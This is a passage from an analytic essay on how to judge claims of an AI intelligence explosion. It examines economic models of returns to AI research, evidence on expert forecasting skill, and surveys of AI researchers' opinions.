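|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, which allocates limited resources | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
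| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. That estimate has a weak basis, because it combines a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual doubling time for chips. For each of the last four fields, the researchers had only a single average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They had far better data for Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Stockfish is also the only case with a central estimate below 1, but that result depends heavily on the method, since simply dividing the growth of output by the growth of effort would have given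 2.4.

Forethought, a research organisation, compared the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1 for AI. Davidson and Houlden, writing for the same organisation, give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. They got the 60% by spreading probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 60% of it above 1, so the figure adds no evidence beyond the range itself. Forethought's work relies heavily on estimates from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation.

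Yudkowsky's case for an explosion gives a reason to distrust all these numbers, which are based on human researchers who could build on each discovery but not use it to enlarge or speed up their own brains. In Jones's equation, a cleverer researcher counts only as some number of ordinary ones. Davidson and Houlden adjust r for AI becoming more intelligent, but nobody has been able to observe how large that effect is.

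Even in the slowing case, software can improve a great deal if progress starts fast enough. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, partly because the company has no extra chips for experiments. If the example with λ − β = −0.2 starts eight times as fast, the first doubling takes six weeks and each later one takes longer than the last. Software improves about fiftyfold in the first year. By the time the pace has dropped back to one doubling a year, almost six years after the start, software is about 33,000 times better. At the old pace of one doubling a year, it would have improved about sixtyfold over the same period. An outsider who hears that returns are diminishing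 should therefore ask how large the initial jump in speed would be.

Allowing for that jump and for a ceiling, Davidson and Houlden think it about 60% likely that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

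### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The simplest model describes a company whose machines do everything. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists ask how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the work. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. They test for a weaker "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or chips.

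In this case, research effort no longer rises one for one with software quality. Let s be the percentage by which effort rises when A improves by 1%. Growth accelerates if s × r is greater than 1, which is the same as the earlier condition, r > 1, when s = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on them have both roughly tripled each year. To work out s, they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

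They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. If the speedup has since reached fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported in a poll, that is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

That conclusion could easily change. The authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% a point. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress of up to tenfold a year. If progress were that fast and nothing else changed, r would be about 2 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. Effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding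 by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the gain from each of them would just have met the 15% threshold.

The authors expect that the effect per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. So their result is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak over the period they measured, but poor evidence about the next few years.

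The calculation leaves out some loops. In one, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model but have not yet estimated its strength. The loop runs through the wider economy that Vinding discusses, which has hardly responded to AI so far. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The loop already operates within individual AI companies, although investors still pay for much of their expansion. Companies may also strengthen one another's loops. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, organisations that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even when none of them is on its own, so the effect might not show up in figures from one laboratory.

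An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than on work in general. A narrow acceleration of this kind would be one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles.

### What economists need to learn from others

An economist can show what follows from a given value of s, but s depends on what AI can do in a laboratory. For instance, if people still have to choose the problems, they become a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and Whitfill, writing for METR, call the link from better AI models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

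*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Observers often say that such agents are finding only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, counting their early successes would exaggerate how far they can replace researchers.

METR tested whether AI models could add to the progress made in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours and $2,500 on each 1% gain, and that most of the time went on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The contest is a good test of what an intelligence explosion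 would need because the easy improvements had already been made, but it involves only one small model and one measure of success.

The other difficulty is that research requires computing for experiments as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden treat research effort as a weighted combination of the two. If computing stays fixed, s is the weight on labour. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so r is 1.25, and the first doubling again takes 12 months.

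| How much research depends on experiments | s | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| A weight of one-fifth | 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months |
| A weight of two-fifths | 0.6 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| Extra labour is useless without more experiments | 0 | 20.9 months | 36.4 months |

The values of λ and β are the same in every row, so two economists who agreed on both could still disagree about whether progress would speed up. (Davidson and Houlden's own range for r already includes a discount for experiments, whereas the estimates for chess and the other kinds of software do not.)

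The middle rows assume that enough labour can always make up for missing experiments. But extra labour may be no use without more experiments, just as extra flour in a recipe is no use without more eggs. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used the relative prices of labour and computing to test which description is closer, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This shows how much the company values experiments, but not whether fewer, better-chosen ones could be enough.

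Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. A fixed stock of chips could then run more experiments each year, and s would move back towards 1. This works for discoveries that researchers can make on small models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would bring no benefit until a bigger computer existed to run it, and a limit on inputs would stop software progress on fixed hardware.

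Economists can at least say how to measure the effect of researchers and computing on AI progress. The best method would be for a laboratory to assign staff and computing to its teams at random and compare their progress, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

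## Checking whether a field's past forecasts came true

Research managers' estimates of what extra staff or computing would achieve are useful only if the managers are good at judging such things, and the same is true of anyone whose opinion about an intelligence explosion rests on experience. Psychologists have studied when experience improves people's judgment and when it only makes them confident. Some forecasts about AI are also now old enough to check.

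### When experience makes people good judges

Psychologists long disagreed about whether experts deserve their reputation. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced the disagreement to which experts each side had studied. Researchers who found that experts performed poorly had mostly studied clinical psychologists and others who predict human behaviour, while those who were impressed had studied physicists and others whose subject matter stays the same. Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the person's knowledge and skill.

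Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection before a blood test shows it. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

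The same person can be an expert at one task but not another. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors judge unpaid bills better than signs of fraud. Intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones. Success in the short term can make them overconfident about the long term, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

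Nobody has had practice predicting an intelligence explosion, but experts get more feedback on some of the five questions than on others. They get the most on inputs, because engineers who forecast chip output or the opening of a power station find out within a few years whether they were right, and then forecast again. Researchers studying extension learn from each larger model whether a method still works, although each result covers only one more step. Evidence on possibility accumulates as machines succeed or fail at one kind of intellectual work after another. Forecasters of timing can check their predictions of milestones along the way, but not of the date when an explosion would start. Experts get the least feedback on returns. A laboratory can check whether its research has sped up, but people still direct the work and the company keeps buying chips, so its staff have never seen AI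 improve itself unaided.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) also distinguishes "grind" from "insight". Grind is a large amount of familiar work, such as developing a video game, and people are fairly good at predicting how long it will take. Insight means having a new idea, and people are bad at predicting when that will happen. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to say when a famous problem will be solved. Chip production is mostly grind. But if building a machine that matches people requires an idea that nobody has had yet, long experience of building AI models won't help experts predict when that idea will come.

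These conditions apply to intuition, but a forecaster can rely on data instead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives a successful example from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who are both on Roko's list. In the first edition (1995), Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. But chess has an agreed rating scale and decades of results, and machine intelligence in general has no such scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that most earlier attempts to forecast AI were not very effective.

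### Three early forecasts

In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He had trained as a political scientist and helped write some of the first AI programs, and he later won a Nobel prize in economics. By 1985, some programs gave useful advice in narrow fields, but none could do most office jobs or clean a house. Even in 2026, machines can't do all the work that people do. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the champion, in 1997, so this prediction came true but took four times as long as they expected.

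Simon made these errors even though few people knew more about AI. His programs had proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, so he had good feedback on such tasks but almost none on seeing, moving about or understanding a conversation. Some people with similar knowledge also disagreed with him. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the early hype to a few prominent voices and notes that others, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were much more cautious. Simon's forecast is therefore better evidence against relying on a famous pioneer than against relying on AI researchers in general.

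Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite kind of prediction. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that early successes in AI would not carry over to harder problems. People can tolerate ambiguity and tell what matters in a situation, and he thought programs could not do this by following rules. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and thought programmers could handle two. He wrote that major progress on the other two, which included chess and ordinary language, would have to wait for a completely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example.

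AI researchers mostly replied to Dreyfus with scorn. In a 1968 paper subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, Seymour Papert of MIT accused him of misunderstanding the technical work. Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT. His critics enjoyed the result, but it disproved only his remark about chess and had little bearing on whether rules could capture common sense.

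Dreyfus did better than his critics on common sense. Through the 1970s and 1980s, programs built from explicit rules repeatedly failed when a problem needed ordinary background knowledge, and researchers later got much further with networks that learn from examples. But those networks run on digital chips, as Deep Blue did, so he was wrong that a different sort of computer was needed. His training helps explain both results. He drew on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger, who had argued that skilled people do not act by consulting rules, and this alerted him to a weakness that programmers had missed. Separating the limits of rule-based programs from those of digital computers was a more technical problem. Frank Rosenblatt had already simulated a simple learning network on an ordinary IBM computer in 1958.

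The third forecast came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician best known for his work on the flow of fluids. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess AI, and his report appeared in 1973. He approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain. But he thought the work meant to connect them, especially building general-purpose robots, had produced little and would continue to disappoint. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search as a problem gets larger.

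Lighthill was largely right for the next 25 years. General-purpose robots did not arrive, and research on speech, vision and planning continued largely as separate specialities. General methods later returned as large networks that handle text, images and computer code. Lighthill was well qualified to see how quickly a search grows, because that is a mathematical question, but he did not foresee how much a trained network could reduce the search. AlphaGo, for example, learned to pick out a few promising moves in a game with far more possibilities than any computer could examine.

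The report also affected the outcome it predicted, because British universities lost much of their AI funding after it appeared. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case, a physician in the early 20th century who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and confirmed his hunches. Lighthill's influence was weaker. General-purpose robots did not arrive in the United States either, so the British cuts can't fully explain their absence.

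In these cases, two outsiders predicted the next few decades better than an insider did. This doesn't mean that outsiders usually do better, because people remember these three forecasts for being bold or causing a quarrel. A fair comparison of disciplines needs a set of forecasts chosen without regard to fame.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala studied past predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the year given for a 50% chance if it stated one. If someone gave a date only for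 partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date without adjustment.

This coding makes very different statements comparable, but it can also create differences. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis by a research project on human-level AI, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" are coded 50 years apart, although speakers probably mean much the same thing by both.

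Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by 50 years or more. They found that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) expected it 16 to 25 years after making their prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise didn't help people predict when human-level AI would arrive.

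The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded the basis of each prediction. One entry in that column, "expert authority", meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. It appeared 62 times, which was also the number of supposed experts. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber were all in both groups, because each had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

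Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the speakers' actual occupations. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added some missing ones, and sorted the resulting 65 predictions by occupation too. Both separated people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, from other AI researchers.

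| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years (Armstrong) | Expected AI in more than 75 years (Armstrong) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | About 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differed by decades, but the medians for futurists and others are based on six people each, and those for the two groups of researchers on 13 and 16. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers may come from who enters each field rather than from better knowledge. If everyone's guess about when AGI will arrive is partly random, and only people who guess that it is near decide to work on it, the specialists will expect AGI sooner than everyone else, even though they started out knowing no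 more.

A more basic limitation is that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction in the database had either failed or was still open. The data show how much people disagreed, but not which group was more accurate. The resemblance between failed and recent predictions is also weak evidence, because only predictions of an early date could have failed by then. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, was still open.

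People who volunteer a prediction in public may also differ from their colleagues. AI Impacts found that six predictions from before 1980 all expected AI within 30 years, the median wait in the data, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. But *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States in 1972, most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. In general, surveys gave dates up to about a decade later than public statements by similar people. Judging the field of the 1960s and 1970s by Simon's predictions therefore means judging it by its most optimistic speakers.

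The data count against the common suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of 55 forecasters, and only 12 had predicted a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts found almost no relation between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

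The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence on accuracy. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity and related events. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

Four of the results concerned tests of AI. Three were on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

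| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply those ratios, which would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on language models improving faster than people expected, so the evidence is closer to that from a single outcome, which would favour the experts' view by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

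The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect optimism about new technology. On clean energy, domain experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters, which this time made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If specialists tend to expect a lot from their own technology, they will look skilled whenever it advances quickly. The experts on AI and on energy were different people, so this is only a possibility, but four related results about AI can't rule it out.

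Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, and such rules suit those questions. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. Kahneman and Klein cite a similar result from a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, worse in eight and about equally well in the rest.

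AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimated in 2015 that predictions of human-level AI were probably too optimistic by roughly decades. This seems to contradict the tournament results, but experts can underestimate next year's models and still predict human-level AI too early. The tournament asked for probabilities on specific tests a few years ahead, while the older predictions mostly came from people who had chosen to announce when machines would match humans.

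The institute's more recent forecasts also look too low, though the final results are not yet in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The best model's horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

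The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and the experts' would prove correct only if the record rose by less than 10% over the remaining period of at least seven months. Neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' median had been proved wrong by then, though panellists who answered in the last few days may have seen the new figure. Superforecasters, who had been more pessimistic about AI than the experts in 2022, were now slightly ahead of them. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had, as one would hope of people who learn from feedback.

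### From benchmark forecasts to an intelligence explosion

Accurate past forecasts are a reason to trust a person on similar questions. Someone who correctly predicted models' test scores in 2025 deserves some trust about their scores in 2027, and so about the early part of the timing question. The record is much weaker evidence that the person can judge returns. A model's score can rise because its developers bought more chips, hired more researchers or found a better algorithm, and a forecaster can predict the score correctly without knowing which of these mattered.

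In the economists' simplest model, a short forecasting record can reveal little. In the model's examples, a forecaster who expects the second doubling of software quality to take as long as the first is wrong by less than two months, whether progress is accelerating or slowing. By the tenth doubling, the two cases differ by more than three years. Two people could therefore have almost identical records so far but hold opposite views about an explosion.

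Another weakness of extending trends, the method that did best in the tournament, is that it works only as long as the trend continues. An intelligence explosion would eventually mean a sharp break from past rates of progress, and this method would not predict the break.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the tournament doesn't show that better forecasters worry more or less about AI. Accuracy on 38 questions may be too rough a measure of skill to reveal a weak relationship. Risk estimates also don't directly measure belief in an intelligence explosion, since some people expect one to go well.

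Building a track record on returns to research effort would require different questions. Each year, economists and laboratory staff could predict, for example, how much less computing a given result will need a year later and how much research effort that saving will take. Outsiders could then learn who understands the link between effort and progress. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on timing, but that would not show whether AGI could then keep speeding up its own improvement.

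## Reading surveys of expert opinion

A survey records what many experts think at one moment, and people often quote the result as the view of a whole field. Before accepting it as such, an outsider should find out who received the questionnaire, who answered it, what the questions were, how the answers differed between groups, and what has happened since.

### The survey of 2012–13

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts directly about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Their survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it is small enough to check by hand. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they sent a short online form to about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted claims that progress would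 be easy. The second group had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. Most of them did technical work and thought the field should return to its original aim of building general intelligence. The third group was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

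| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
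| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, so its answers dominate the bottom row. The overall median year of 2040 is the same as that group's, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The overall 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years is also higher than the medians of three of the four groups. A simple average of the four group medians would be about 64%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, and those groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses.

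Experts also choose whether to respond, and someone who thinks that superintelligence is a confused idea has little reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether such refusals mattered, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by email. Three then answered, and their answers did not suggest that the other non-respondents expected later dates. But we can learn very little about the hundreds who never responded from three people who answered under pressure, and comparing dates does not address Dreyfus's objection, which was to the question itself.

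The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It then asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of that point, so these answers are conditional on HLMI. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. Someone who held both views would have to put the chance of superintelligence by 2080 at 25% or more. According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most-cited authors gave that a 50% chance.

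The question also didn't specify how machines would reach superintelligence. A respondent could expect it within 30 years because human engineers would keep improving their methods, without thinking that AI would speed up its own development. The answers therefore bear on extension and timing, but only indirectly on returns.

The groups differed most on the 30-year figure, which was 90% for the AGI researchers and 50% to 60% for everyone else. Like their early dates for human-level AI, the AGI researchers' higher figure may reflect who enters the field rather than what they learn there. The groups also don't correspond to disciplines. Of the 170 respondents, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers, 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists, and six were engineers outside computing. The form didn't list economics as a discipline. The survey therefore can't settle whether SarahC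 and Roko were right about electrical engineers, and it provides even less evidence about economists.

The survey first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let respondents choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). Since then, developers have built the leading AI models by training neural networks on very large datasets with large amounts of computing power. The ranking was a poor guide to where the next decade's progress would come from, though respondents had not dismissed these approaches and nobody yet knows what HLMI will require. Readers cannot check the dates by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance in the same way until the 2040s.

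### Asking whether the argument is right

AI Impacts has put the question of an intelligence explosion to much larger samples. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people took part. Most questions went to only some of them to keep the form short, and about 880 answered one of three questions on an intelligence explosion.

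The first question sets out an argument. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents then said how likely they thought it was that the argument was broadly correct. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 299 answers were spread widely:

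| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Among AI researchers, 29% lean towards the argument, 47% lean against it, and 24% consider it about as likely as not to be right. Reporting all three groups is fairer than adding the middle group to one side. An enthusiast who does that can truthfully say that 53% consider the argument at least about as likely as not to be right, while a sceptic can say that 71% consider it no more likely than that.

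The other two questions assume that HLMI exists. AI Impacts defines HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question is how likely it then is that machine intelligence will dramatically increase global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The other is about machines that are "vastly better than humans at all professions". The table gives the median answers from the three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare.

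| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These answers changed little in seven years, although the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Perhaps the researchers changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive but not about what would follow. That would be reasonable, since timing and returns are separate questions. Or perhaps they had no firm view about what would follow and gave round numbers each time. The answer bands also hide movement. In 2023, 47% of respondents chose a band below 41–60%, so the median would have dropped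 a band if another 4% had done the same.

Only the first of the three questions comes close to asking about returns, and it asks whether the feedback "could" have this effect, which is easier to agree with than a claim that it would. The second question asks about technology in general. Progress could become ten times faster because companies ran billions of cheap machine researchers, even if none were more intelligent than a person. The third counts machines as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine of ordinary ability at a thousandth of the cost would qualify. Someone could therefore answer yes to the second or third question and still expect no superintelligence.

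The survey's low response rate creates far more uncertainty than its sample size. With 299 answers, chance alone would move the 29% who lean towards the argument by only about five percentage points either way. But 85% of the invited researchers did not take part. The true share would be about 4% if none of them leaned towards the argument and about 89% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

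Evidence about who declines to take part helps narrow the possible bias from non-response. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their views on AI's future, and offered $50 for a completed form. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average, but those who did had opinions much like everyone else's. Among them, 59% gave HLMI at least a 5% chance of extremely bad results, against 58% of all respondents. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. These findings make a large bias less likely, though they can't rule out differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that are unrelated to seniority or background.

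Researchers in the same survey also estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of a given input. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less effort from researchers and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If they are right, suddenly adding many machine researchers to a fixed stock of chips would help less than enthusiasts expect. But far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. The effect of halving a human workforce is also a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it several hundredfold.

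AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and that 1,580 remained after people invited by mistake were removed. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The corresponding year was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

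AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its names. The survey therefore includes too few of the people whose first-hand evidence on returns would be most useful, though including fewer company staff also removes some bias. The respondents also answered well over a year before Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude performs, the kind of evidence that ought to change a researcher's mind about returns.

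### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098. A newspaper's choice of which date to print can therefore decide whether its readers think experts expect human-level AI within their lifetimes.

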